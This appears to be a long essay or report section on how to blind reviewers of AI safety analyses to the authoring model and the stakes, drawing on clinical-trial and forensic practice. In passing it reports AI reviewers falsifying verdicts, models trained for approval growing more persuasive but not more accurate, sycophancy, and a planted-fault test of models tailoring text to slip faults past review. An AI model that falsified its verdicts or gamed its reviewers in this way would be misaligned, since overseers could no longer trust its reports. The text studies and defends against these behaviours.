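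Blind reviewers who can only approve or reject still have to choose a threshold for approval. If they privately choose 80%, the head of safety learns from an approval that they think the analysis is at least 80% likely to be sound, which isn't enough to justify either release. Asking for probabilities, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem, because reviewers can estimate *p* without knowing *B* or *L*, and the head of safety can compare their estimate with the bar for release.

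That works only if people can put sensible numbers on their beliefs. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the early research in 1982 and found that people are usually overconfident on hard questions, but weather forecasters do well. A forecaster gives a probability of rain every day and soon learns whether it rained, but a reviewer of safety analyses may wait months to learn whether she was right. If the company holds the agent back, she may never find out.

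A reviewer's stated confidence is hardest to check when the required confidence is highest. Suppose a reviewer judges 20 analyses in a year and gives each a 99% chance of being sound. If she is right about the odds, there is an 82% chance that all 20 hold up. If the true figure is 95%, that chance is still 36%, so a year without failures does little to show which figure is right. The coordinator could pool the records of all thirty reviewers, but she could then correct only for their average overconfidence, not for any one reviewer's.

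For the hospital release, the head of safety probably shouldn't rely on anyone's 99%. She could ask for more tests of the agent, or start with a release small enough to bring *L* down to 9, which a 95% analysis would justify. Telling the reviewers about the hospitals wouldn't solve this problem, because it wouldn't make them better at distinguishing 95% from 99%.

### Would reviewers work harder if they knew?

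The stakes also affect how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose the same analysis is 95% likely to be sound, and one more check would settle whether it is. For the test machines, the head of safety would approve without the check and gain 0.5 on average. With the check, she would approve only a sound analysis and gain 0.95 on average, so the check is worth 0.45. For the hospitals, she would reject without the check and gain nothing, so the check is worth 0.95. A reviewer who does not know the stakes cannot tell that the check is worth about twice as much for the hospitals.

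It is less clear whether a reviewer would do better work if she knew the stakes. Most of the evidence concerns money. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments on payment for performance, and the most common result was no change in average performance. Payment helped mainly in tasks where extra effort improves results. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) offered students in Nairobi very large sums for avoiding well-known errors of reasoning. The students took about 40% longer but did only slightly better, if at all.

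Those students had their own money at stake, whereas a reviewer who hears about the hospitals only learns that other people could suffer. Still, the results suggest that high stakes do more to make people work longer than to improve their insight. More time helps with some of a reviewer's work, such as checking every test log against the figure in the text, but may not help her notice an assumption that nobody has questioned.

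Reviewers who don't know the stakes may also pay less attention. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes the prevalence effect, in which people are more likely to miss things that rarely occur. If only one analysis in fifty has a serious fault, reviewers will get used to finding none. Telling them that a particular analysis matters might make them more attentive, but it might also change their standard of proof, as it did for some AI reviewers. Expecting to justify their verdict to someone whose views they don't know can also make reviewers think more carefully, without their being told the stakes.

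The coordinator can instead put more work into important cases without saying why, but reviewers may notice. Suppose 10 analyses in 100 are high-stakes, and reviewers get three days for each of those and one day for each of the rest. A reviewer given three days then knows that the analysis is high-stakes. If the coordinator also gives three days to 9 of the 90 ordinary analyses, chosen at random, the probability that a three-day analysis is high-stakes falls to 10 in 19. If every reviewer reviews all 100 analyses, these decoys increase each reviewer's total from 120 days to 138.

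Adding reviewers reveals less about the stakes than allowing extra time. If the coordinator sends an analysis to six people instead of three, each working alone to the usual deadline, none of them needs to know about the others. Suppose each has a 40% chance of missing a particular fault. If their misses are independent, the chance that all of them miss it falls from 6.4% with three reviewers to 0.4% with six. The gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same faults, and colleagues who talk to each other may work out how many of them have the same document. Sending important work only to the most senior people would reveal the stakes even more clearly.

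### How hiding information can affect the author's effort

Authors' effort also depends on what reviewers know. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) models an evaluator who gets a subjective impression of a project's quality. She chooses in advance whether to see the author's ability as well, but she can't commit in advance to a standard for acceptance. The ideal standard would balance giving authors a reason to work with selecting good projects. If she sees their ability, she varies her standard with it too much. Compared with the ideal, she is too strict with weak authors and too easy on strong ones.

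Models A and B from the earlier example, whose analyses are sound 90% and 60% of the time, show why. Suppose a reviewer wants to be 90% sure that an analysis is sound before she approves it. Model A's analysis meets that standard before she opens it, so she approves it unless she finds something against it. Model B's starts at odds of 1.5 to 1 and needs to reach 9 to 1, so she has to find evidence that is six times as likely in a sound analysis as in an unsound one. Extra care makes little difference to whether A's analysis passes, because it would probably pass anyway. It may make little difference for B too, if it can't produce evidence that strong.

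If the names are hidden and each model writes half of the analyses, every analysis starts with a 75% chance of being sound, or odds of 3 to 1. To pass, it needs evidence that is three times as likely to appear in a sound analysis as in an unsound one. Both models now have a reason to take care, but selection is worse. An analysis by B that only just passes has an 82% chance of being sound, well below the bar, while one by A that only just fails has a chance of nearly 96%.

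*First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) analyses a similar choice for auditions, where the evaluator may be biased against a group of applicants. If her bias is strong enough, the evaluator herself prefers a blind audition, because it gives the most able applicants a strong incentive to work.

Taylor and Yildirim assume that the evaluator forms a subjective impression, which fits the review of a safety analysis well. They also assume that the evaluator can't commit to a standard, which fits less well because a company can publish its standard before the model starts writing. A model has no obvious dislike of hard work, but its developer pays for the computing time and decides how long the model spends on an analysis, so the incentive may act on the developer. If the verdicts are used in training, they will also shape the model's later work.

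The idea that an author who tries harder produces something better fits AI models least well. The models that Wen and colleagues trained for approval became more convincing without becoming much more accurate. A demanding standard might therefore make the company's analysis more persuasive but no sounder.

Taylor and Yildirim's evaluator hides the author's ability from herself, but similar reasoning applies to hiding the stakes. If a product team expects reviewers to relent when a launch is a week away, it has less reason to have the analysis checked properly beforehand. Reviewers who don't know the launch date can't relent because of it.

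### Faults that appear only in context

Suppose a model writes a passage in which a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose of a drug. In a novel the mistake may be part of the plot, but in a hospital's instructions it could kill someone. A reviewer who doesn't know which text she is reading can still flag the dose and let someone else decide whether it matters. But she would have no reason to flag a correct adult dose in instructions for a children's ward if she didn't know the instructions were for children.

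The coding agent could have the same problem. Suppose it asks permission only before deleting files above a certain size. That might be a sensible safeguard in an office but dangerous in a hospital where patients' records are small files. Reviewers need to know where the agent will run to see the fault, but knowing that also lets them guess at the stakes.

Forensic scientists have a procedure for information that is both useful and liable to bias. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed it for DNA samples that are hard to read because they are degraded or contain DNA from several people. An analyst who has seen the suspect's profile may read an ambiguous result in the way that fits him. Under their procedure, a case manager who knows the background decides what to test, and the analyst works in this order:

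1. She interprets the sample from the crime scene. She records which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed, how likely it is that the test missed something, and which variants would include or exclude a person.
2. She sees the profile of anyone whose DNA she would expect to find, such as the victim, and updates her record.
3. She calculates how common it would be for someone in the population to fit the remaining DNA.
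4. Only then does she see the suspect's profile.

The analyst may still change her first interpretation if she documents the change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, object that this makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. In their version, linear sequential unmasking, the examiner also records how confident she is before she sees anything else. She can revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, but if she was sure of it, a second examiner might have to review it blind, or the rules might forbid the change. They also suggest simpler limits, such as capping the number of changes or letting examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it.

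*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extends the method to expert decisions in general, because people can reach different decisions when they see the same information in a different order. According to the summary in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts start with the evidence itself, then receive other relevant information, beginning with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

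For the safety analysis, the stages might look like this:

| What reviewers receive | What they record |
|---|---|
| The analysis alone | A probability that it is correct, every fault they find, and how sure they are of each |
| Where the agent will run and what it can reach | A second probability, any new faults, and the reason for each change |
| The launch date, the bonuses and the bar for approval | Nothing, because these go only to the decision-maker |

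If a reviewer lowers her estimate from 90% to 60% because small files can be patients' records, the head of safety can check that reason. If she writes only that hospitals are risky, she has probably changed her standard rather than her view of the evidence, and the head of safety can use her original 90%.

### Does the order make a difference?

Evidence for the procedure is thin. In a reply to the original proposal, the biologist Jeffrey Wells pointed out that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysis, so nobody would know whether the new rules had helped. Krane and colleagues answered that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune to such a basic human tendency. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, found that several of the studies they cited had tested only students.

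A direct test has since given a discouraging result. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people to assess how likely a fictional rapist was to reoffend. Most had no experience of such work. Everyone filled in a standard risk scale, learned that the correct result was a below-average risk, and said how closely their own assessment would follow that result. One group saw only the facts the scale required. Another also saw irrelevant details of the case before completing the scale, and a third saw them afterwards.

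The irrelevant details drew people away from the scale's result, and seeing the details later did not prevent this. The data were about six times as likely if the timing made no difference as if it helped.

Critics of the experiment objected that the method requires that assessors never see irrelevant information, and that real assessors don't learn the correct score halfway through. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that there is often little guidance on which facts in a case are relevant, so experts probably do use irrelevant ones. They agree that researchers still need to test other parts of the method, such as documenting changes, and to test experts.

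In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, a study of deaths from a single gunshot wound, participants who had formed a conclusion from the autopsy also changed it to fit the background information. The order in which they received the two made no difference. But an autopsy often can't show whether such a wound was suicide, murder or an accident, so they may have been right to rely on the background. The researchers expect order to matter little when the physical evidence either reveals almost nothing or settles the question. The evidence in most safety analyses probably falls between those extremes.

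These results suggest that a coordinator shouldn't expect staged disclosure to make the second verdict unbiased. In the risk experiment, the people who saw the details late had already completed the scale without them, and the bias entered when they decided how much to rely on the scale. Staged disclosure does provide a first verdict that the context can't have affected, as long as nobody is allowed to overwrite it.

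### Telling reviewers the stakes and asking them to forget

Reviewers who know the stakes may not be able to disregard them when asked, although asking would be simpler than hiding the stakes. Judges make a similar request when they tell jurors to ignore inadmissible evidence. Oberlader and Verschuere cite a meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues (2006) of 48 tests with 8,474 participants, in which such evidence still influenced verdicts. Dror calls it a fallacy that people can remove a bias by willpower, and warns that trying can make it worse.

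Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, cite research in which people couldn't reconstruct what they would have thought before they learned something, even when they were told to try or offered money for succeeding. They then tested whether language models can do better, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, which are both old now.

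Each model made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers varied the person's race and gender, or left both out, so they could compare each answer with the same model's answer when it had neither detail. They measured the difference between the two answers in log-odds. A difference of 1.34, for example, would move a 50% chance of "yes" to either 79% or 21%.

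| What the model received | Distance from blind answer, Qwen | Distance from blind answer, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A version without them, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

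The instructions reduced some of the systematic differences between groups, but all of them moved the models further from their blind answers. Asking a model to imagine that it didn't know was the worst. Some of this movement may have come from the added wording, which could shift answers even if the model had nothing to ignore.

Models can also overcorrect. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the user when judging disputes between the user and someone else. When told not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user. A reviewer who hears that her colleagues' bonuses depend on a launch, and that she must disregard this, might likewise reject a sound analysis to prove her independence.

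Giving the model an answer from a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the information worked much better. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer, and the significant differences between racial and gender groups disappeared. In the disputes, however, GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy's answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, so some favouritism remained.

Stakes differ from race, gender and a user's side of a quarrel, but there is no obvious reason they would be easier to forget. With an AI reviewer, the coordinator doesn't need to rely on forgetting, because she can open a fresh session without the stakes and use that verdict directly. This also prevents an informed copy from overruling it. She can't do this with a human reviewer, so she has to decide what to withhold before the review starts.

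### What reviewers may want to know for themselves

Reviewers also have a claim to know what their work is for. A reviewer might be happy to check an analysis of a coding agent for hospitals but refuse if the agent were for a weapons system. If she learns about the weapons only afterwards, she can't take her work back. Hiding the purpose to get an unbiased verdict doesn't settle whether it was fair to her.

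The coordinator can avoid much of this conflict by asking for consent when people join the reviewer pool. She can list every kind of use their verdicts might support and let them opt out of any they object to. A reviewer who has accepted both hospitals and test machines has consented to either, even if she doesn't know which she is working on. The opt-out also keeps off the panel people who might falsify a verdict to prevent a use they oppose, as some of the Claude reviewers did. But the list has to be honest and fairly specific, since consent to "commercial and government uses" would mean very little.

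Blind reviewers also can't object if the company misuses their verdicts. Three people who gave the analysis a 60% chance of being correct would have good reason to object to a hospital release, but they can't if they don't know about it. Once their verdicts are final, and preferably before the release, the coordinator should therefore tell them what the decision was and what it was for. The coordinator should also give them someone other than the head of safety to complain to. Telling them may make the stakes easier to guess next time, because they will know more about the kind of work they receive.

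## How can both kinds of blinding be run together and tested?

The precautions so far give the coordinator conflicting jobs. If she strips traces of the model from the safety analysis, she learns which model wrote it. She also draws the reviewers and relays their questions, so one careless remark from her could undo the blinding on both sides. It is safer for the coordinator to deal only with the reviewers and for a clerk to deal with the model.

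| Step | Who does it | What that person doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Store the final analysis, remove identifying details and label it with a random code | Clerk | The reviewers |
| Draw three reviewers and send them the coded text | Coordinator | The model and the stakes |
| Give a probability that the analysis is correct, list its faults and guess who wrote it | Reviewers | The model and the stakes |
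| Lock the verdicts so that nobody can change them | Coordinator | The model and the stakes |
| Tell the decision-maker which analysis the code refers to | Clerk | The reviewers |
| Weigh the verdicts, the model's record and the stakes, and decide | Decision-maker | The reviewers, unless she needs their names |

The clerk keeps the key that links codes to models, and the coordinator keeps the list of reviewers. The head of safety knows the model and the stakes throughout, so she can't discuss the analysis with anyone in the pool until the coordinator has locked the verdicts. If the company uses staged disclosure, the reviewers give their second verdict before the clerk opens the key. Afterwards, the coordinator tells the reviewers what the company decided.

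Every analysis needs its own code. If all of one model's analyses were labelled "X", a reviewer who recognised the model behind one would know that it wrote the rest. The EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved*, part of the current CONSORT guidance, warns of the same problem in trials that give all patients on a drug the same group code.

Questions to the model pass through two people. The coordinator rewords each question, then the clerk puts it to the model and removes identifying details from the answer. The clerk may still guess that a statistician asked the question, and the coordinator may recognise the model's style, so neither should review the analysis. *APOS*, the protocol for a trial of antibiotics in jaw surgery, similarly lets only people who take no part in treating or assessing patients use the system that assigns treatments. If a small company has one person do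 both jobs, that person should keep a copy of every message they pass on so that someone else can check the messages later.

### When the key may be opened

Trials normally reveal which patients received which treatment only once nobody can change the data any longer. In *A double-blind randomised controlled investigation into the efficacy of Mirococept (APT070)*, a kidney-transplant trial, staff first verify the data and identify any breaches of the protocol. *Effects of Shuhe granules on chronic pain in patients with rheumatoid arthritis* adds a stage in which the statistician knows which patients were in group A and which in group B, but learns which treatment each letter stands for only after finishing the analysis. A developer comparing its own model with a competitor's could do the same, so that its analyst can't choose the calculation that favours the company's.

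Trials also need rules for unblinding in an emergency, because a doctor may have to know what a patient has taken. A safety review will need them less often, since the head of safety already knows which model and agent the analysis concerns. But she might be unreachable on a Saturday when a reviewer notices a working password for a customer's system in the analysis, and the security engineer who has to disconnect the agent wouldn't know which one it is.

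*ABCD-Trial*, the protocol for a trial in the nerve disease ALS, tells investigators to find out which treatment a patient is receiving only if knowing will change what they do immediately. Often they can assume that the patient is taking the active drug. The engineer could likewise disconnect every agent under test until Monday without asking which one is at fault.

If that would do too much damage, the engineer needs the key. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine and other drugs divides access to the key among three people. A physician asks, a clinical lead authorises the request, and a pharmacist opens the envelope and tells only that physician. Here the engineer would ask, the coordinator would authorise the request, and the clerk would tell only the engineer, so the reviewers would stay blind.

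If a reviewer must learn the model's identity, she should record her verdict first. *Evaluating the efficacy and safety of acotiamide* similarly asks investigators, if possible, to report on the drug before anyone opens the code. The key to the models' identities is safer in a computer system than in a sealed envelope, since researchers have held envelopes up to the light. In the DOLFIN trial of feed supplements for newborns, *Trial protocol* requires clinicians to log in with a single-use code and enter their reason for unblinding.

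Finding a serious fault isn't reason enough to open the key, because finding faults is the reviewers' job. *The effects of esketamine and treatment expectation in acute major depressive disorder* likewise states that serious adverse events should not routinely lead to unblinding.

### Asking reviewers to guess

To find out whether the blinding held, the coordinator can ask reviewers which model they think wrote the analysis and let them answer "don't know". Researchers often summarise the answers with Bang's blinding index, proposed in 2004:

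> index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

With 60 correct guesses, 20 wrong ones and 20 "don't know" answers, the index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. Random guessing between two models gives about 0, and perfect recognition gives 1. Researchers often accept values between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding, but Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang call such cut-offs ad hoc in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (2025).

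In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) applied the index to AI output. Ten cardiologists checked 3,495 estimates of how well a patient's heart was pumping. An AI had made about half of them, and sonographers (ultrasound specialists) had made the rest. The AI could have traced the heart's outline in every beat, but the researchers showed its tracing of only one so that its work would look like a sonographer's.

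The cardiologists guessed the source correctly 1,130 times and wrongly 845 times, and were unsure 1,520 times. The index was 0.07 for the AI's estimates and 0.09 for the sonographers' (the paper's text swaps these two figures). The blinding was good by the usual standard, but 57% of the definite guesses were right, which is very unlikely to be luck with so many guesses. In a later trial with brain scans of newborns, *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists were right 26.8% of the time, wrong 24.9% and unsure 48.3%. However, measurements and scans reveal much less about their source than twenty pages of prose.

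"Don't know" answers pull the index towards zero, and *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes*, a paper on imperfectly blinded trials, explains that some people may give them just to seem balanced. In one cholesterol trial, investigators pressed unsure patients to guess. By the counts that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reproduce, 124 out of 246 guessed right, about as many as expected by chance, so these patients probably didn't know. The coordinator could press unsure reviewers to guess too.

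She should calculate the index for each model separately and compare the results. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* describes an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 treated patients thought they had received real acupuncture, as did 36 of 45 who had received a sham. Both groups guessed in much the same way, so the patients couldn't tell the treatments apart. The index is 0.5 for the treated patients and −0.6 for the others, and the first figure alone would wrongly suggest that blinding had failed. Reviewers who always guess their own company's model would likewise score 1 on its analyses and −1 on a competitor's without recognising either model.

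A simpler measure avoids this problem. The coordinator takes the share of a model's analyses that reviewers correctly attribute to it and subtracts the share of other models' analyses that they wrongly attribute to it. In the earlier example of a reviewer who favoured one model, these shares were 70% and 10%. The difference, 0.6, is also the fraction of her bias that remained after blinding.

Bang's index also has to change when there are more than two candidate models. With four models, a random guesser is right 25% of the time and wrong 75%, so the formula gives −0.5 instead of 0. Dividing the wrong guesses by the number of wrong options corrects this. For *k* models:

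> index = (correct − wrong / (*k* − 1)) / all answers

With four models, 60 correct, 20 wrong and 20 unsure answers now give 0.53. The correction assumes that random guesses are spread evenly over the models, so the difference in shares is still more reliable if reviewers favour one model when guessing.

The clerk can run a guess test on the model too. He gives a fresh copy of the model everything the original received, including the reworded questions, and asks it to pick the three reviewers from the pool of thirty. If it guesses at random, each name it picks has a one in ten chance of being right.

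### Why the CONSORT guideline dropped guess tests

The CONSORT checklist for trial reports used to include how researchers had assessed the success of blinding. In *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010) removed this item because there was little evidence for the practice and they doubted that such tests were valid. The 2025 version didn't restore it.

As the EQUATOR Network explains, patients and doctors often know by the end of a trial how well the patient has done. A patient who feels much better may guess that she got the real drug, and if the drug works she will often be right, even if the blinding was perfect. Gevers-Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues ran into this problem with a trial of manual therapy in *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking*. Treatment effects were much larger in unblinded participants, but earlier responses to treatment may have influenced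 what people in the placebo group believed.

The same thing can happen with AI outputs. Suppose model A's analyses are sound 90% of the time and model B's 60%, and reviewers approve 80% of sound analyses and 40% of unsound ones. The reviewers can't recognise either model's style, but they attribute the analyses they approve to A, which has the better reputation, and the rest to B. They will correctly attribute 76% of A's analyses and 36% of B's. If each model writes half of the analyses, the overall index is 0.12, higher than in the heart trial, even though the reviewers recognised neither model.

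The heart trial may contain a trace of this effect. On average, cardiologists changed the AI's estimates by about 3.5 percentage points when they guessed the source and by 1.9 points when they were unsure, so a visible mistake may sometimes have prompted the guess. (With the sonographers' estimates, the difference was much smaller.)

The coordinator could reduce the problem by running the guess test before the review, on colleagues who won't be on the panel. She would give them only analyses that have already proved sound, half by each model, so that quality reveals less about which model wrote them. Even then, the test would measure only what people believe about the source, not whether that belief changes their verdicts.

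### Telling some reviewers at random

To measure how blinding affects verdicts, the coordinator can tell a random half of the reviewers what she would normally hide. For example, she draws six reviewers instead of three, tells three of them which model wrote the analysis, and compares the two groups over many analyses. The decision-maker should agree beforehand to use only the blind verdicts. The reviewers shouldn't discuss the analysis until all six have submitted their verdicts.

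She can test the effect of knowing the stakes in the same way, as long as the blind group receives an irrelevant notice of similar length and tone. The experiment by Gupta and colleagues had no such notice. She should again ask for probabilities as well as verdicts.

This comparison underestimates the effect of a model's name if blind reviewers can partly recognise the model. The reviewer who favours one model by 10 points when she sees its name still favours it by 6 when she doesn't, so the experiment measures an effect of only 4 points. The guess test makes it possible to correct for this. Blinding left 0.6 of the bias in place and removed 0.4, so dividing the 4 points by 0.4 gives the full 10. The correction assumes that her bias depends only on which model she thinks wrote the text.

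The esketamine trial uses a balanced placebo design, which varies what people are told separately from what they receive. A coordinator could copy this design by putting the wrong model's name on some analyses. This would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the text, but reviewers who found out might stop trusting anything she told them. She can test whether hiding the name makes a difference without lying to them.

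### Planted faults

To test whether knowing the reviewer helps the model get faults past review, the company needs analyses with known faults. An engineer could take fifty sound analyses and plant one fault in the evidence for each, such as a test that doesn't support the claim resting on it. The model then writes up each analysis three times: with no information about the reviewer, with a description of the actual reviewer, and with a description of someone else. If reviewers miss more faults when the model has the right description than when it has the wrong one, the model is tailoring its text to the reader, not just writing differently because it was given a profile.

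Someone has to check that every version still contains the planted fault, because the model might correct it. Each reviewer reads only one version of an analysis, and some analyses should have no planted fault, to identify reviewers who object to everything. The result also depends on the model's instructions. The engineer can learn what the model is capable of by telling it to get the analysis approved by any means, but has to use its usual instructions to learn what it would normally do.

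Reviewers who know they are being tested may take more care. In a 1977 American study of forensic laboratories, analysts made more errors on test samples disguised as real cases than on samples they knew were tests.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has run disguised tests since 2015. It replaced a crime laboratory that *Science, evidence, law, and justice* associates with a notorious public failure of justice. A separate quality division prepares fake cases, keeps the answers and slips them in among real cases from the police. The division aims for fake cases to make up about 5% of each section's monthly work.

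*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the division had submitted 973 fake cases by the end of 2018. Analysts had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. They recognised some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, and another because a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. Analysts who report a test win a coffee-shop gift card, so the division learns about flaws in its fake cases. Those who mistake a real case for a test pay a dollar.

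The answer key can also be wrong. One analyst found methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, because the quality division had contaminated it. The answer key for a fault planted in a safety analysis also needs checking, since a reviewer who disagrees with it may be right.

Examiners can make no errors in a blind test and still leave many comparisons undecided. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, looked at 51 of the laboratory's fake firearms cases, in which examiners judged whether bullets and cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one. But they called 225 of the 529 comparisons with a definite right answer (43%) inconclusive, including 74% of those where the items came from different guns. The paper gives an overall figure of 40.3% because it also counts items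 unfit for comparison in the total.

The laboratory accepts "inconclusive" as a satisfactory answer, and it had made some of the evidence difficult on purpose, but 74% is still a lot of undecided cases. A developer that lets reviewers say "can't tell" should therefore report how often they do so, as well as how often they are wrong.

The developer could add five faulty analyses to every hundred real ones, with the clerk keeping the answers. When they join the pool, reviewers should agree to unannounced tests. The clerk has to intercept the verdicts on planted analyses before the head of safety acts on them, because an approval could otherwise lead to a real release. Hundl and colleagues estimate that running a programme like Houston's takes at least two full-time staff.

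### How many judgements a test needs

If the company plants five faulty analyses a year and sends each to three reviewers, it gets 15 judgements. Even if the reviewers catch every fault, their true miss rate could be as high as 18% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Comparing two conditions takes far more judgements.

The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If reviewers flag a share *p*₁ of outputs in one group and *p*₂ in the other, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is about

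> 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose blind reviewers flag 33% of outputs and the company wants to know whether revealing the stakes lowers this to 23%, roughly the drop that Gupta and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on subtly harmful responses. It needs about 310 judgements per group. To detect a fall to 30%, it needs about 3,760 per group. The number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so a 3-point drop takes about 12 times as many judgements as a 10-point drop.

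The test needs fewer analyses if both groups judge the same ones. One group then cannot flag more simply because it received worse analyses, and only the analyses on which the two verdicts differ can affect the result. If *d* is the share of analyses on which the verdicts differ and *δ* is the fall to be detected, the number of analyses needed is about 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

Blinded and unblinded doctors disagreed on 22% of patients in the median trial that Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied. The table shows how many judgements are needed per group at that rate and at 12%, which might be realistic for an AI reviewer that judges each output in two fresh sessions.

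| Fall in outputs flagged | Different analyses | Same analyses, 22% disagreement | Same analyses, 12% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% to 23% | 310 | 165 | 86 |
| 33% to 30% | 3,760 | 1,910 | 1,040 |

A reviewer would remember an analysis they had already judged, so the coordinator would give each analysis to two people, one blind and one informed. To detect the larger fall, she would need 330 reviews, or 11 from each of the thirty people in the pool, which is feasible over a year or two if a review takes a day. Detecting the smaller fall would take 127 reviews from each person, which isn't feasible in that time. Ten cardiologists could give He and colleagues 3,495 judgements because each judgement typically took about a minute.

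Even 330 reviews by thirty people aren't fully independent, because one lenient reviewer affects eleven of them. The coordinator can balance this by having everyone review some analyses blind and others informed. But a reviewer who has been told the stakes of one analysis may wonder about the stakes of the next.

A small panel can therefore detect a large effect of the model's name or the stakes, but it can't rule out a modest one. Suppose a pilot study has 30 judgements in each group, and reviewers flag 10 outputs when blind and 7 when informed. The 95% interval for the change in the flagging rate when reviewers are informed runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the company shouldn't report "no effect". It could learn more from the same reviewers by comparing the probabilities they give, which can shift from 85% to 78% while the verdict stays the same, or by giving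 them two-page extracts that take an hour to review instead of a day.
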